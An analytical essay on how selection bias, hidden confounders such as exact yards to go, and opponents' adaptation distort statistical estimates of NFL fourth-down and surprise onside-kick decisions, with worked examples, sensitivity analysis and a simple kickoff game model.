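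The balance check doesn't help either, because it covers only the recorded variables. *Strong ignorability* requires the analyst to have measured every relevant variable, as *Propensity Score Methods in Health Technology Assessment* explains.

Analysts can, however, sometimes get hold of a variable that was missing before, and see how much the answer changes.

### The ball's exact position

Since 2016 the NFL has used radio chips to track the position of every player and the ball about ten times a second. Lopez, who by then worked for the league, compared the ball's position on first down with its position on fourth down to get the exact distance each team needed in the 2017 to 2019 seasons.

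The play-by-play records give the distance only in whole yards. By the league's convention, "fourth and one" covers every distance under two yards. But plays labelled fourth and two needed a median of about two yards, which suggests that in practice the scorers round to the nearest yard.

On fourth and one, the teams that went for it typically needed 0.70 yards, while the teams that kicked needed 0.98, about ten inches more. On fourth and two, the difference was only three inches. With inches to go, about 70 per cent of teams went for it, and about 79 per cent of those attempts succeeded. At the long end of fourth and one, about 30 per cent went for it, and 55 per cent of those attempts succeeded.

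Exact distance is therefore a confounder. It was also private information, since the coach could see where the ball was and the analyst could see only a "1". Yam and Lopez required paired plays to have the same recorded yards to go, but the exact distances could still differ.

Lopez repeated the earlier study on the new seasons, first with the label and then with the exact distance:

| | Gain per kick, in points of win probability | 95% confidence interval | Wins per team per year |
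|---|---|---|---|
| Distance as labelled | 3.8 | 2.6 to 4.9 | 0.35 |
| Exact distance | 2.2 | 0.6 to 3.4 | 0.22 |

About 40 per cent of the estimated gain disappeared. The gain per kick was twice as large as in the first study, but the wins per year were about the same, so the calculation must have included fewer kicks. Dividing the wins per year by the gain per kick gives about nine kicks per team per season, compared with about 18 in the first study.

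The 40 per cent is rough. *Introducing the Next Gen Stats Decision Guide*, which describes a fourth-down tool that the league later built on the tracking data, gives a success rate of 77 per cent for distances under half a yard, 72 per cent for 0.5 to 1.5 yards, and 59 per cent for 1.5 to 2.5 yards. At those rates, an extra half-yard lowers the chance of success by 3 to 7 percentage points. If a team's chance of winning is about 15 points higher after a success than after a failure, the extra half-yard lowers win probability by at most about 1 point, whereas Lopez's estimate fell by 1.6.

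Chance may explain some of the difference, since the two confidence intervals overlap. But the published success rates may also understate the effect of distance, because only a minority of teams go for it with a long yard to gain, and those teams may have other reasons for confidence.

### Why matching widened the gap

Matching on the recorded variables also widened the hidden difference in distance between attempts and kicks. For all fourth-and-one plays, Lopez used the play-by-play data to estimate each team's propensity score, its probability of going for it, and compared the exact distances of attempts and kicks with similar scores. The gap was wider than the overall 0.28 yards at nearly every level of the score, and more than half a yard among teams with low scores.

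An invented example of 400 plays labelled fourth and one shows how this happens. The team needs half a yard on half of the plays and a yard and a half on the rest. The records don't show which distance applies, but they do show whether the team is trailing late in the game or tied early in the game. Each of the four combinations of distance and game situation has 100 plays.

| | Went for it, ½ yard | Went for it, 1½ yards | Kicked, ½ yard | Kicked, 1½ yards | Extra distance needed by teams that kicked |
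|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trailing late | 95 | 65 | 5 | 35 | 0.47 yards |
| Level early | 35 | 5 | 65 | 95 | 0.47 yards |
| All plays | 130 | 70 | 70 | 130 | 0.30 yards |

Over all the plays, the kicking teams needed 0.30 yards more on average than the teams that went for it. Pairing each kick with an attempt from the same row, as matching on the score would do, widens the gap to 0.47 yards. If each extra yard lowers the chance of success by 20 percentage points, the hidden error grows from 6 points to about 9.

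A team tied early in the game has little reason to go for it, so most of the few that do need only half a yard. A team trailing late goes for it at almost any distance, so most of the few that kick have a long way to go. The unmatched comparison includes many attempts by trailing teams that had little to do with distance, and these narrow the gap in distance between teams that went for it and teams that kicked. Matching on the score removes the differences in choice that the score explains, so distance accounts for a larger share of those that remain.

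Lopez called this effect "squeezing the balloon", a name he took from a 2013 health research simulation study by Brooks and Ohsfeldt. Reducing imbalance in the recorded variables increases it in the unrecorded ones. A reply, *Propensity score methods and unobserved covariate imbalance* (2014), argued that the study's conclusions followed from its assumptions about how people were assigned to treatment.

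A change to the invented example supports the reply. Suppose a short distance always doubles the chance of an attempt, so that 80 trailing teams go for it at the short distance and 40 at the long one, compared with 20 and 10 level teams. The kicking teams then need 0.27 yards more on average than the teams that go for it, both before and after matching. So matching does not always widen a hidden gap, but Lopez's measurements show that it did on real fourth downs.

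In the raw data, the bias from trailing teams and the bias from short distances partly cancel. Matching on the score and on team strength removes the first and can enlarge the second, so the matched estimate may be further from the truth than the unmatched one.

### What the correction left

The corrected gain from going for it is still positive, even at the low end of its confidence interval, 0.6 points per kick. A gain of 0.22 wins a year is about one extra win every four or five seasons. *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for their Investigation* (2023), a survey that discusses Lopez's finding, still reports near-universal agreement among researchers that NFL teams had been too conservative.

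The estimated gain also depends on the model used to turn game situations into chances of winning. Yam and Lopez averaged two such models. The gain was 3.6 wins over the 13 seasons with one model and 5.9 with the other. The difference, about 0.18 wins a year, is larger than the 0.13 wins a year that Lopez's correction removed.

To measure this uncertainty for each play, *Analytics, have some humility* (2023) re-estimated win probability on many resampled versions of the historical data. It recommended a choice only when the estimates gave enough confidence that that choice was better than the others. Far fewer fourth-down decisions were obvious than analysts had thought. The average over thousands of kicks can be positive even if many individual kicks were close calls.

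Tracking data still do not show which play the coach called or how the defence would have lined up against a different formation, and Lopez also mentions that the quarterback's health is hard to measure. Any of these could affect both the decision and the result.

### How strong another hidden factor would have to be

Analysts cannot rule out such factors, but they can use *sensitivity analysis* to estimate how strong one would have to be to erase the result. A crude version compares other factors with exact distance. Accounting for exact distance cut the estimated gain by 1.6 points, to 2.2. Another factor would need about 1.4 times that effect to bring the estimate to zero, but only about 40 per cent of it to bring the low end of the confidence interval to zero.

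Rosenbaum's more formal version, from 1987, works on matched pairs. If the matching has captured everything relevant, the two members of a pair were equally likely to be the one who took the risk. Γ (gamma) is the factor by which a hidden difference could multiply the odds for one of them. Γ = 1 means there is no hidden bias, while at Γ = 2 one member could have had a two-thirds chance of being the risk-taker. The analyst calculates the most a hidden factor could distort the result at each value of Γ, and raises Γ until that factor and chance alone could explain the result.

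Lin, Fogarty and Xu (2026), in *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies*, apply this to a 1964 study that paired 36,975 heavy smokers with similar nonsmokers. In 122 pairs exactly one of the two men died of lung cancer, and in 110 of those it was the smoker. If smoking were harmless and the paired men had no hidden differences, we would expect about 61. To explain away the result, a hidden factor such as a gene would have to make one man's odds of smoking 5.6 times those of his partner. We would then expect the smoker to be the one who died in about 104 of the 122 pairs, and 110 would no longer be very surprising.

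A rough calculation gives a Γ for fourth downs. If going for it made no difference, a hidden factor could still make the attempt look better than the kick in up to Γ/(1 + Γ) of the pairs. If the results of the two plays in a pair differ by *a* points of win probability on average, this could create a false gain of up to

*a* × (Γ − 1) ÷ (Γ + 1)

Setting *a* at 8 points is a guess, based on a success being worth about 15 points more than a failure. The formula then gives Lopez's corrected gain of 2.2 points when Γ is about 1.8, and the low end of his interval when Γ is only about 1.2. The Γ needed to reach 2.2 points would be about 2.6 if *a* were 5 points and about 1.6 if it were 10. The finding is therefore much easier to overturn than the one on smoking.

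To judge whether a Γ of 1.8 is plausible, it helps to separate a hidden factor's link to the choice from its link to the outcome. Duan, Engelman and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Methods for Sensitivity Analysis of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, give a formula for this:

Γ = (ΛΔ + 1) ÷ (Λ + Δ)

The hidden variable multiplies the odds of taking the risk by Λ (lambda) and the odds of a better outcome by Δ (delta). A variable that doubles both odds gives a Γ of 1.25.

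We can put Lopez's figures for exact distance into this formula. From the longest to the shortest fourth and one, the share of teams that go for it rises from 30 to 70 per cent, which multiplies the odds of going for it by about 5.4. The success rate rises from 55 to 79 per cent, which multiplies the odds of success by about 3.1. Together these give a Γ of about 2.1, enough to erase the corrected gain. But two plays with the same label usually differ in distance by much less. If each effect were a third as large on the log-odds scale, Γ would be only about 1.1.

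So to account for the gain, a hidden factor would have to differ between nearly every attempt and its paired kick about as much as inches to go differ from a long yard to go. A weaker factor could still make the gain statistically doubtful, because Lopez had only three seasons of data.

Even these figures probably overstate the hidden factor's power. Rosenbaum's method assumes the worst case, in which the factor is perfectly correlated with the results. In the smoking study, every man who died in the 122 pairs would have to carry the gene and every surviving partner would have to lack it, although the real genetic links to lung cancer are modest. When Lin and colleagues instead assumed that each man's chance of carrying the gene was between 10 and 90 per cent, the Γ needed to overturn the result rose from 5.6 to 14.5.

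In the worst case for fourth downs, the hidden advantage always goes to whichever play in each pair turned out better. Real advantages are less reliable. About a fifth of attempts fail even with only inches to go, and some long ones succeed. A hidden factor that only shifted the odds, as distance does, would need a Γ above 1.8 to erase the gain.

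## Trailing teams and the rise in fourth-down attempts

Differences in exact distance make going for it on fourth down look better than it is, while attempts by trailing teams make it look worse. Daly-Grafstein's selection model accounts for both errors, and which one is larger depends on how far the team has to go.

### Free choices and forced ones

Daly-Grafstein treated the results of attempts that teams never made as missing data and estimated them from all fourth downs in the 2014 to 2021 seasons. Adams had estimated a single correlation between choosing to go for it and succeeding, but Daly-Grafstein found that the sign of the correlation depends on the situation. It is positive when a team has more than one reasonable option, because better teams go for it more often in the same situation. It is negative when the state of the game forces a team to go for it, because worse teams are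 in that position more often. Success rates calculated from attempts alone are therefore too high on fourth and short and too low on fourth and long.

An invented example shows how this happens. Strong teams and weak teams each face 50 fourth downs at each distance. On fourth and one, coaches choose freely, and strong teams go for it twice as often as weak ones. On fourth and eight, teams go for it only when they are losing late in the game, which happens to weak teams four times as often as to strong ones.

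| | Strong teams' chance | Weak teams' chance | Attempts by strong teams | Attempts by weak teams | Observed success rate | Rate if all went for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth and one | 75% | 55% | 40 | 20 | 68% | 65% |
| Fourth and eight | 40% | 20% | 5 | 20 | 24% | 30% |

An analyst who looked only at attempts would conclude that needing eight yards instead of one lowers the chance of success by 44 percentage points, when the true drop is 35. The analyst would then advise coaches to go for it a little too often at short distances and not often enough at long ones.

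The change of sign may also explain why Adams's correlation was close to zero, at −0.04. His data included both free and forced choices, and a positive correlation among the free choices could have cancelled a negative one among the forced choices. If so, his result doesn't rule out selection bias in the success rate at any particular distance.

A selection model still needs a variable that affects whether a team goes for it without changing the chance of success. The score is a poor candidate, since a team that is losing badly is probably a worse team. The strength of the team's defence is a better one. In Newsday, Ben Johnson, coach of the Chicago Bears, attributed his boldness to his "confidence in our defense" to stop opponents near the goal line. A good defence makes a failed attempt less damaging, so it should make a coach bolder, and it isn't on the field during the attempt. Teams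 with good defences may have better or worse offences than average, though, so an analyst would have to adjust for that.

### Underdogs on fourth and five

In *Fourth Down Conversion Frequencies Are Higher Than You Think*, Brill and Wyner (2024) measured how team strength affects fourth-down conversion at a medium distance. Their model gave teams a 44 per cent chance of converting on fourth and five, which surprised them because both would have guessed about a third. Nine members of Brill's fantasy football league guessed 36 per cent on average.

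Records from 2006 to 2021 supported the model. Teams converted 42.7 per cent of their fourth-and-five attempts and 43.4 per cent of their third-and-fives. But bookmakers had rated the teams that went for it on fourth and five as underdogs by an average of 1.7 points, so Brill and Wyner expected an average team to convert at a higher rate.

They fitted a curve relating success to distance and the point spread. They also kept only the first fourth-down attempt in each drive, which left 7,688 of 8,258 attempts. A drive can include a second attempt only if the first worked, so later attempts come from teams that have already succeeded on that drive.

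For evenly matched teams, the estimate on fourth and five was 43.7 per cent, one percentage point above the raw rate. A seven-point difference in the spread changed the chance of success by about two percentage points, so correcting for the teams being 1.7-point underdogs should add only about half a percentage point. The other half probably comes from the smooth curve, which also uses data from neighbouring distances. Chance alone would make the raw rate uncertain by about half a percentage point either way even if all 8,258 attempts had been fourth and fives, and far fewer were.

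The correction matters more for particular teams. Brill and Wyner estimated a 40 per cent chance for a 14-point underdog and a 47 per cent chance for a 14-point favourite. The correction accounts only for the strength that bookmakers can see before the game.

Team records from 2025 show a similar pattern. *2025 Offensive and Defensive Fourth Down Conversion Rates*, a table on the website Draft History, lists each team's attempts, wins and losses. The seven teams that won five games or fewer averaged 33 attempts each and converted 46 per cent of them. The eight teams that won at least twelve averaged 24 attempts and converted 61 per cent. Some of the gap in conversion rates must arise because converting fourth downs helps a team win.

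Bad teams' extra attempts lower the league's average success rate only slightly. If all 32 teams had tried equally often and each group of teams had kept its success rate, the overall rate would have been 55.8 per cent instead of 55.2. The effect is larger at distances where almost every attempt is made in desperation.

### The league changes its habits

For years analysts could only guess how fourth-down attempts would have gone in situations where coaches chose not to go for it, but coaches then began to go for it in many of those situations. According to Fox Sports' *Why NFL Offenses Are Going For It on Fourth Down* (2025), teams went for it 463 times in 1994, 456 times in 2004 and 451 times in 2014, so Romer's work had no visible effect on the totals for more than a decade. In 2024 they went for it 766 times, which was 60 per cent more often per game than in 2014. Before the fourth quarter,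 teams ran nine fourth-down plays from inside their own 40 in 1994 and 67 in 2024.

The rise in attempts can be used to test whether coaches in 2014 were picking their best opportunities. If they were, the success rate should have fallen as attempts increased. With a correlation of 0.3 in the selection model, an increase in attempts from 42 to 71 per cent of fourth and ones would have lowered the success rate from 65 to about 60 per cent, because the added attempts would have worked only about 52 per cent of the time.

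Between 2014 and 2024, teams went from attempting 42 per cent of fourth-and-ones to attempting 71 per cent, and their success rate rose from 65 to 71 per cent. Ryan Brill, Ronald Yurko and Abraham Wyner also note in *Analytics, have some humility* that success across the league has not declined as attempts have become more common.

Out of every 100 fourth and ones in 2014, teams went for it on 42 and converted 65 per cent of those, or 27.3. In 2024 they went for it on 71 and converted 71 per cent, or 50.4. If the 42 plays that coaches would have tried anyway still worked 65 per cent of the time, the 29 added attempts must have produced the other 23.1 conversions, a success rate of about 80 per cent.

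| | Attempted, 2014 | Attempted, 2024 | Converted, 2014 | Converted, 2024 | Implied success of added attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fourth and ones | 42% | 71% | 65% | 71% | 80% |
| Fourth and ones in the opponents' half | 70% | 88% | 64% | 72% | 103% |

Even a rate of 80 per cent is hard to believe, because it is about what Lopez found for attempts with only inches to go, and coaches were already going for it on most of those. The added attempts should have included many with a longer yard to go, where he found a success rate of 55 per cent.

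In the opponents' half, the same calculation gives the added attempts an impossible success rate of more than 100 per cent. Teams converted 44.8 of every 100 fourth and ones there in 2014 and 63.4 in 2024, a gain of 18.6 successes from 18 added attempts. The calculation's assumption must therefore be wrong, and the plays that coaches would already have tried in 2014 must have become more likely to work by 2024. If the added attempts succeeded 79 per cent of the time, like Lopez's fourth and inches, the success rate on the plays coaches would already have tried must have risen from 64 to about 70 per cent. If the added attempts succeeded less often, that rate must have risen by more.

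Luck weakens this conclusion because the calculation magnifies small errors. If about 200 of the 451 attempts in 2014 were fourth and ones, the 80 per cent figure has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The calculation for the opponents' half divides by only 18 added attempts per 100, so its standard error is probably more than 20 points. One pair of seasons can't establish that the older group improved, so the case for improvement depends on whether anything happened that would have caused it.

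### What could have raised the success rate

The best-known change is the "tush push", in which the quarterback takes the ball and dives forward while teammates push him from behind. The play succeeded 92.3 per cent of the time in 2022, when it was new to opponents (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). According to ESPN figures in 6abc's *Why don't all teams use the unstoppable tush push*, teams across the league have succeeded on fourth and one 84.8 per cent of the time with the play since 2022, and 67.0 per cent without it.

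The tush push could have raised a 67 per cent conversion rate to the 71 per cent of 2024 only if teams had used it on more than a fifth of their fourth-and-one attempts. They probably used it less often, since the Philadelphia Eagles, who used it most, ran it only 116 times on all downs between 2022 and the early part of the 2025 season. Selection bias also affects the tush push's 18-point advantage over other plays. Teams with strong offensive lines choose it, and they probably choose it when they need only inches, so some of the advantage comes from stronger teams and shorter distances.

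If all the 2024 attempts had succeeded at the 67 per cent rate for other plays, the 29 added ones would have worked about 70 per cent of the time instead of 80. The 70 per cent figure is probably a little low, because leaving the play out also removes some of the easiest attempts.

The tush push also came too late to be the main cause. By early October 2020, two years before the play appeared, teams were already going for it on 69 per cent of fourth and ones and converting 77 per cent of them, according to Lopez in ProFootballTalk (2020). Those figures cover only a few weeks of games, and early-season rates vary a lot. Fox Sports' *4th down tries on a record-setting pace early in NFL season* put the conversion rate for all distances at 57.4 per cent after five weeks of 2020, compared with 58.7 per cent at the same point in 2012, when teams went for it much less.

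Better quarterbacks are another possible explanation. Fox Sports pointed to the rookies of 2024, four of whom completed 25 of 31 fourth-down passes between them. One of the four, Washington's Jayden Daniels, converted 15 of 17 fourth-down plays. But if those 31 passes had succeeded at the league's average rate of 57 per cent, the season would have had only about seven fewer successes in 766 attempts, or one percentage point. Fox Sports also chose these players after they had succeeded. Daniels's case also shows how selection could grow stronger. His teammate Terry McLaurin said that Washington's early run of successful attempts gave the team confidence, and that coach Dan Quinn would let the offence try whenever the distance was manageable. A coach who goes for it because his quarterback is good at it raises the success rate among attempts without improving any team's chances.

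Desperate attempts have also become a smaller share of the total. When teams that are level or ahead start going for it, the average success rate can rise even if no team's chances change, because the new attempts come from better teams. The bias from trailing teams therefore shrinks as the sample widens. The success rate over all distances rose from 46 per cent in 2014 to 57 per cent in 2024, and this shift must explain part of the increase, since desperate teams often need many yards.

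Team strength can explain much less of the difference on fourth and one alone. Brill and Wyner estimate that the success rate rises by two percentage points for every seven points of spread, so the added teams would have to be about 50 points stronger than the old ones to succeed 80 per cent of the time rather than 65. No real spread comes close to that. Some desperate teams have problems that the pre-game spread misses, such as a quarterback injured in the second quarter, but these problems would have to be both common and severe to explain the gap.

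Fox Sports' *NFL's fourth-down revolution and new rules lead to record-low punts in 2025* reports that new kickoff rules moved the average starting position more than five yards forward in two years, which brings more drives into the part of the field where going for it makes sense. Kickers also improved, helped by a rule that lets teams prepare the kicking balls in advance. In 2025 they tried a record 105 field goals from 55 yards or more. Better kicking raises the break-even rate for going for it, so a coach near the edge of field goal range should now need a better chance of success to go for it, which would raise the success rate of his fourth-down attempts.

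All these changes happened in the same ten years that coaches changed their minds, so we can't tell from the rise in the success rate how good the coaches' original selection was. If the correlation was zero, a general improvement of about 6 percentage points explains the fourth-and-one figures. If it was 0.3, the improvement must have been about 11 points. Comparing third and one over the same seasons would help to tell which is right, because any general improvement should appear there too.

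### The 2025 and 2026 seasons

NFL teams attempted 886 fourth-down conversions in 2025 and made 489 of them, or 55.2 per cent, according to the league's team-by-team table. That is 120 more attempts and about 52 more successes than in 2024, a success rate of about 43 per cent on the additional attempts. The theory that teams take their best opportunities first predicts this lower rate, but chance could easily move the 43 per cent by 17 points in either direction. The 2025 season may also have had more long attempts than 2024.

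According to PFF's *Is the tush push losing its edge*, the Eagles had their lowest conversion rate with the play in 2025, while the Buffalo Bills, San Francisco 49ers and Cincinnati Bengals did well with their own versions. The Eagles converted 11 of 21 fourth downs of all kinds, which was below the league average. Their opponents had had three years to study the tush push, and officials were watching it more closely after a proposal to ban it fell two votes short in May 2025 (Front Office Sports, 2026). Success rates from 2022 were a poor forecast for 2025 because defences had changed.

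Published totals of fourth-down attempts for 2025 differ. The Fox Sports article on punting gives 837 attempts and 462 conversions, both already records, but it appeared with one week left to play. Adding a week at the season's average pace brings the attempts to almost exactly the NFL's total of 886. PFF's *Identifying the NFL's most and least aggressive teams on fourth down* gives an average of 30.75 attempts per team, or 984 in all, and lists 46 for the Carolina Panthers, compared with the NFL's 40.

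PFF doesn't define an attempt, but its count may include plays cancelled by a penalty, which the official totals leave out. A penalty against the defence often gives the offence a first down, so an official success rate can miss some attempts that worked. Attempts per game rose in both counts, by about 73 per cent between 2015 and 2025 in PFF's figures and by about 85 per cent between 2014 and 2025 in the official ones. Mixing the two counts in one series would create a false jump of about 11 per cent.

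Some analysts go further and remove the desperate attempts. Sports Info Solutions' *The Best 4th Down Decision Maker is Still in Detroit* excludes attempts by teams with less than a 10 per cent chance of winning. This is a reasonable way to judge a coach's boldness, and it removes some of the bias from forced attempts. But the opposite bias from free choices is still there, so the success rate of the remaining attempts may be further from the truth than the unfiltered rate.

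Rankings of the most aggressive coaches differed during the 2026 season, which was still under way in early December. At the end of October, *Ben Johnson is going for it on fourth down* (Smith, 2026) reported that Johnson was going for it even more than Dan Campbell of the Detroit Lions, who had just tried a fourth down on his own 24-yard line late in a game against Green Bay. Two weeks later, *Lions vs. Patriots matches up this year's two most aggressive head coaches* (Smith, 2026) ranked Campbell and the New England coach at the top. A few games or a different measure of aggressiveness can reorder such a list.

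### Random error in win probability

Fourth-down advice is also uncertain because of random error in the win probabilities, which Brill, Yurko and Wyner measured by resampling past games. Their data from 2006 to 2021 contain 229,635 first-down plays but only 4,101 games with a winner. Every play in a game shares the same result, so the plays provide much less information about winning than the same number of independent plays would. In simulations, the effective sample size was about half the number of plays.

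They created each new dataset by *bootstrapping*. They drew games with replacement, so that some appeared several times and others not at all, and then drew drives within each game in the same way. They fitted the whole decision model to each of 101 such datasets and counted how many of the models preferred each option. They called a recommendation confident if at least 83 per cent of the models agreed, and uncertain if fewer than 67 per cent did.

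By this standard the researchers were confident about 48 per cent of the fourth downs from 2018 to 2022 and uncertain about 27 per cent. In 44 per cent of cases the estimated difference between the best two options was less than one percentage point of win probability. Coaches kicked 91 per cent of the time when the researchers were confident that kicking was right, but went for it only 49 per cent of the time when the researchers were confident that they should.

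One of their examples is a 2023 game in which New England trailed Indianapolis by four points in the third quarter and faced fourth and three on the Indianapolis 17. In the analyst Ben Baldwin's model, going for it was a strong choice, worth 3.6 percentage points more win probability than a field goal. In Brill, Yurko and Wyner's model, the gain was 1.1 percentage points, with a 90 per cent interval from −4 to +5, and the field goal was the better choice in 44 per cent of the resampled models.

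Bootstrapping can't detect selection bias, because each of the 101 datasets comes from the same recorded plays. If the attempted cases were unusually promising, they are unusually promising in all 101, and the models would produce similar estimates that are all wrong. Brill, Yurko and Wyner acknowledge that their intervals cover sampling error but not errors in the model, and they name the exact distance and the play call as hidden factors.

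In the New England example, the model estimated that an attempt had a 48 per cent chance of success. It put the chance of winning at 49.9 per cent after a success, 32.5 per cent after a failure, and 39.7 per cent if the team tried a field goal. An attempt would therefore match a field goal at a success rate of (39.7 − 32.5) ÷ (49.9 − 32.5), or about 41 per cent. If hidden advantages among the teams that usually try such plays had inflated the estimated success rate by seven percentage points, the field goal would have been the better choice.

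A smaller bias, of two percentage points, would lower the value of going for it by about a third of a point of win probability. That is small compared with an interval nine points wide, so random error is the greater worry for a coach making this one decision. The bias matters more over thousands of fourth downs, because many calls with an estimated edge of less than a third of a point would be small mistakes, all in the same direction.

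## Surprise onside kicks and the opponent's response

The tush push worked less well once defences had studied it. Another football play, the *onside kick*, depends even more on what the opponents expect.

After scoring, a team normally kicks the ball deep so that its opponents start far from the goal line they are attacking. A riskier option is the onside kick, a short kick that the kicking team tries to recover, which the rules allow once the ball has travelled ten yards. If it works, the team that has just scored gets the ball again, but if it fails, the opponents start near the middle of the field.

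### Two kinds of kick in one record

Most onside kicks come from teams that are losing late in the game and need the ball back at once. Their opponents expect the kick and send on a "hands team" of players who are good at catching. A few onside kicks take the opponent by surprise.

The football analyst Brian Burke separated surprise onside kicks from expected ones in 2009. *4th and 1 at your own 39.62556*, a thread on a Northwestern University sports forum, reproduces what appears to be his article, and Passes and Patterns' *Given the Boot* (2019), a review of research on kickoffs, credits him with its main figures. Kicking teams recovered 26 per cent of all onside kicks. They recovered about 20 per cent when their chance of winning was below roughly 15 per cent, so that the opponents were probably ready, and 60 per cent when their chance was higher. The 60 per cent comes from 103 kicks and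 has a standard error of 4.8 percentage points. The three rates imply that only about 15 per cent of attempts were surprises.

Other writers repeated the 60 per cent success rate, probably from the same data. A January 2011 article in Slate gave that rate for the previous ten seasons, counting a kick as a surprise if the kicking team had more than a 20 per cent chance of winning. In *Is the Onside Kick an Effective Strategy?*, Cardozo (2023) used later data and a similar definition and found success rates of 42 per cent for surprise kicks and 11 per cent for expected ones.

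All three analysts inferred surprise from the state of the game. Watching the kicks is a better method, and *Are NFL Coaches Risk and Loss Averse?* (Urschel and Zhuang, 2011) used it to classify the 2009 season's kicks. According to Dow Jones (2011), Urschel went through 2,592 kickoffs. Kicking teams recovered a quarter of the onside kicks and a larger share of the surprise ones. But one season contains very few surprise onside kicks. Fox News' *Non-fourth quarter onside kicks of 2009* lists five failures in a row before the first success. If each kick had a 60 per cent chance of success, five straight failures would happen about 1 per cent of the time.

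### Why the surprise kick looked like a bargain

Burke valued a deep kick at −0.7 expected points for the kicking team, a recovered onside kick at +1.2 and a failed one at −2.1. The break-even rate is therefore

(−0.7 + 2.1) ÷ (1.2 + 2.1) = 42.4 per cent

At a 60 per cent recovery rate, a surprise onside kick is worth 0.6 × 1.2 − 0.4 × 2.1 = −0.12 points, which is 0.58 points better than a deep kick.

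In 2011 the league moved the kickoff forward from the 30-yard line to the 35, so a failed onside kick gave the opponents slightly worse field position. In *Evaluating The Surprise Onside Kick*, Bullard assumed that either team would recover the ball at midfield, where possession is worth 2.04 points, and kept the 60 per cent recovery rate from the earlier seasons. This made the surprise kick worth 0.6 × 2.04 − 0.4 × 2.04 = +0.41 points. In 2016 the league improved the receivers' starting position after a *touchback*, a deep kick that they cannot or choose not to return. Bullard recalculated the values in *The Payout of Surprise Onside Kicks Has Never Been Higher*.

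| | Deep kick | Onside kick at 60% | Gain from the onside kick | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kickoff from the 30 | −0.70 | −0.12 | 0.58 | 42.4% |
| Kickoff from the 35 | −0.51 | +0.41 | 0.92 | 37.5% |
| Touchback rule of 2016 | −0.78 | +0.44 | 1.22 | 32.5% |

The gain doubled in these calculations even though the success rate included no new surprise kicks. Cardozo's break-even rate of 40.6 per cent is close to Burke's, but a success rate of 42 per cent barely exceeds it.

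Slate applied the 60 per cent success rate to opening overtime with an onside kick, which no team had ever done. It put the break-even rate there at 40 per cent under new playoff rules, so it recommended trying one. Even with a standard error of 4.8 points, 60 per cent is clearly above 40, but the standard error measures only chance variation in the 103 kicks.

### Receivers who were out of place

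Coaches did not pick those 103 moments at random. Slate itself advised teams to kick onside when the receiving team had been running back early to block or standing too far from the ball, as the New York Giants had done against Philadelphia a few weeks earlier. New Orleans opened the second half of the February 2010 Super Bowl with the best-known surprise onside kick and recovered it. Indianapolis did not have its hands team on the field, according to Tsodikov, a student project on overtime kicks.

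Suppose that receivers are out of place on one kickoff in ten, and that a surprise onside kick works 70 per cent of the time on those kickoffs and 40 per cent of the time on the rest, where it is just as unexpected. If two thirds of the attempts come when the receivers are out of place, the observed success rate is 60 per cent. If the attempts were spread evenly over all kickoffs, the rate would be 43 per cent, barely above Burke's break-even rate. When the receivers are in place, an onside kick would be slightly worse than a deep one.

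Like the exact distance on fourth and one, the receivers' position is private information.

### A game in which the receivers adapt

Even if coaches had chosen at random when to kick onside, the 60 per cent recovery rate would still depend on how rarely they did so. Burke expected that a team known for surprise onside kicks would recover fewer of them. But its deep kicks would improve, because opponents who had to watch for a short kick could not block as well for their returner.

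A simple game puts numbers on this. The kicking team chooses an onside kick or a deep one. The receivers choose, before they know which is coming, whether to *drop back* and block or to *stay up* near the ball. An onside kick works 60 per cent of the time if they drop back and 20 per cent if they stay up. With Burke's values, and an invented value of −0.50 for a deep kick when the receivers stay up, the kicking team's expected points are:

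| | Receivers drop back | Receivers stay up |
|---|---|---|
| Onside kick | −0.12 | −1.44 |
| Deep kick | −0.70 | −0.50 |

Neither team can settle on one choice. If the receivers always drop back, the kicking team should always kick onside. But then the receivers should always stay up, which makes the deep kick better, so they should drop back again. In equilibrium each side plays a *mixed strategy*, choosing unpredictably between its two options, as in Adams's model of fourth downs.

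Let k be the share of kickoffs that go onside. Receivers who drop back concede an average of −0.70 + 0.58k, and receivers who stay up concede −0.50 − 0.94k. In equilibrium these are equal, so k = 0.20 ÷ 1.52, or about 13 per cent. The same calculation for the kicking team gives the share of kickoffs on which receivers stay up, 0.58 ÷ 1.52, or 38 per cent. The success rate of onside kicks is then 0.62 × 60 + 0.38 × 20, or about 45 per cent.

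| Share of kickoffs that go onside | Receivers' best reply | Success rate | Points per kickoff | Forecast if 60% held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Drop back | 60% | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| 13% | Stay up 38% of the time | 45% | −0.62 | −0.62 |
| 30% | Stay up | 20% | −0.78 | −0.53 |
| 100% | Stay up | 20% | −1.44 | −0.12 |

An analyst who assumed a fixed success rate of 60 per cent would recommend kicking onside every time, and the team would lose 0.74 points per kickoff compared with never kicking onside. Real receivers have to learn how often a team kicks onside, so they would not switch all at once at 13 per cent, and the success rate would fall more gradually than in the table.

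At the equilibrium, an onside kick and a deep kick are both worth −0.62 points. Having the onside kick as an option still gains the team 0.08 points on every kickoff, because the threat of it makes deep kicks better too. That is about six points over the 80 or so kickoffs in a season. An analyst who compared only the two kicks would find no difference and might conclude that the onside kick adds nothing.

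The 13 per cent depends heavily on the invented figure of 0.20 points lost by receivers who stay up. If they lost 0.10 points instead, the equilibrium share would be 7 per cent. Both shares are far above what teams did. From 2010 to 2017 the league averaged 9.4 surprise attempts a season, according to NFL Football Operations' *What Can Player Tracking Data Tell Us About the Onside Kick?* (2019). With some 2,560 kickoffs a season, that is fewer than one in 250.

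It seems coaches could have tried more surprise onside kicks, but that depends on the game's assumption that the kick works 60 per cent of the time whenever receivers drop back. If the true rate on such kickoffs were 43 per cent, as in the earlier example, the best mix would gain only about a third of a point over a season. Urschel and Zhuang explained the rarity of surprise kicks by coaches' aversion to risk and loss, but coaches who were waiting for the receivers to make a mistake would have kicked onside just as rarely.

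### What a random trial could measure

Suppose the league had picked a few kickoffs at random each season and made teams kick onside. Coaches would not have chosen when to do it, and in the example the trial would have found a success rate of 43 per cent instead of 60. But receivers would still have been dropping back, because a few extra onside kicks a season would not have been worth preparing for. The trial would have measured how often a rare onside kick succeeds on an ordinary kickoff. A coach who wanted to kick onside one time in eight would need a different experiment, in which randomly chosen teams did so for long enough that their opponents noticed.

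Potential-outcomes notation allows only one Y(1) for each occasion, but the result of an onside kick depends on how often the team has kicked onside before and how often the opponents expect it to.

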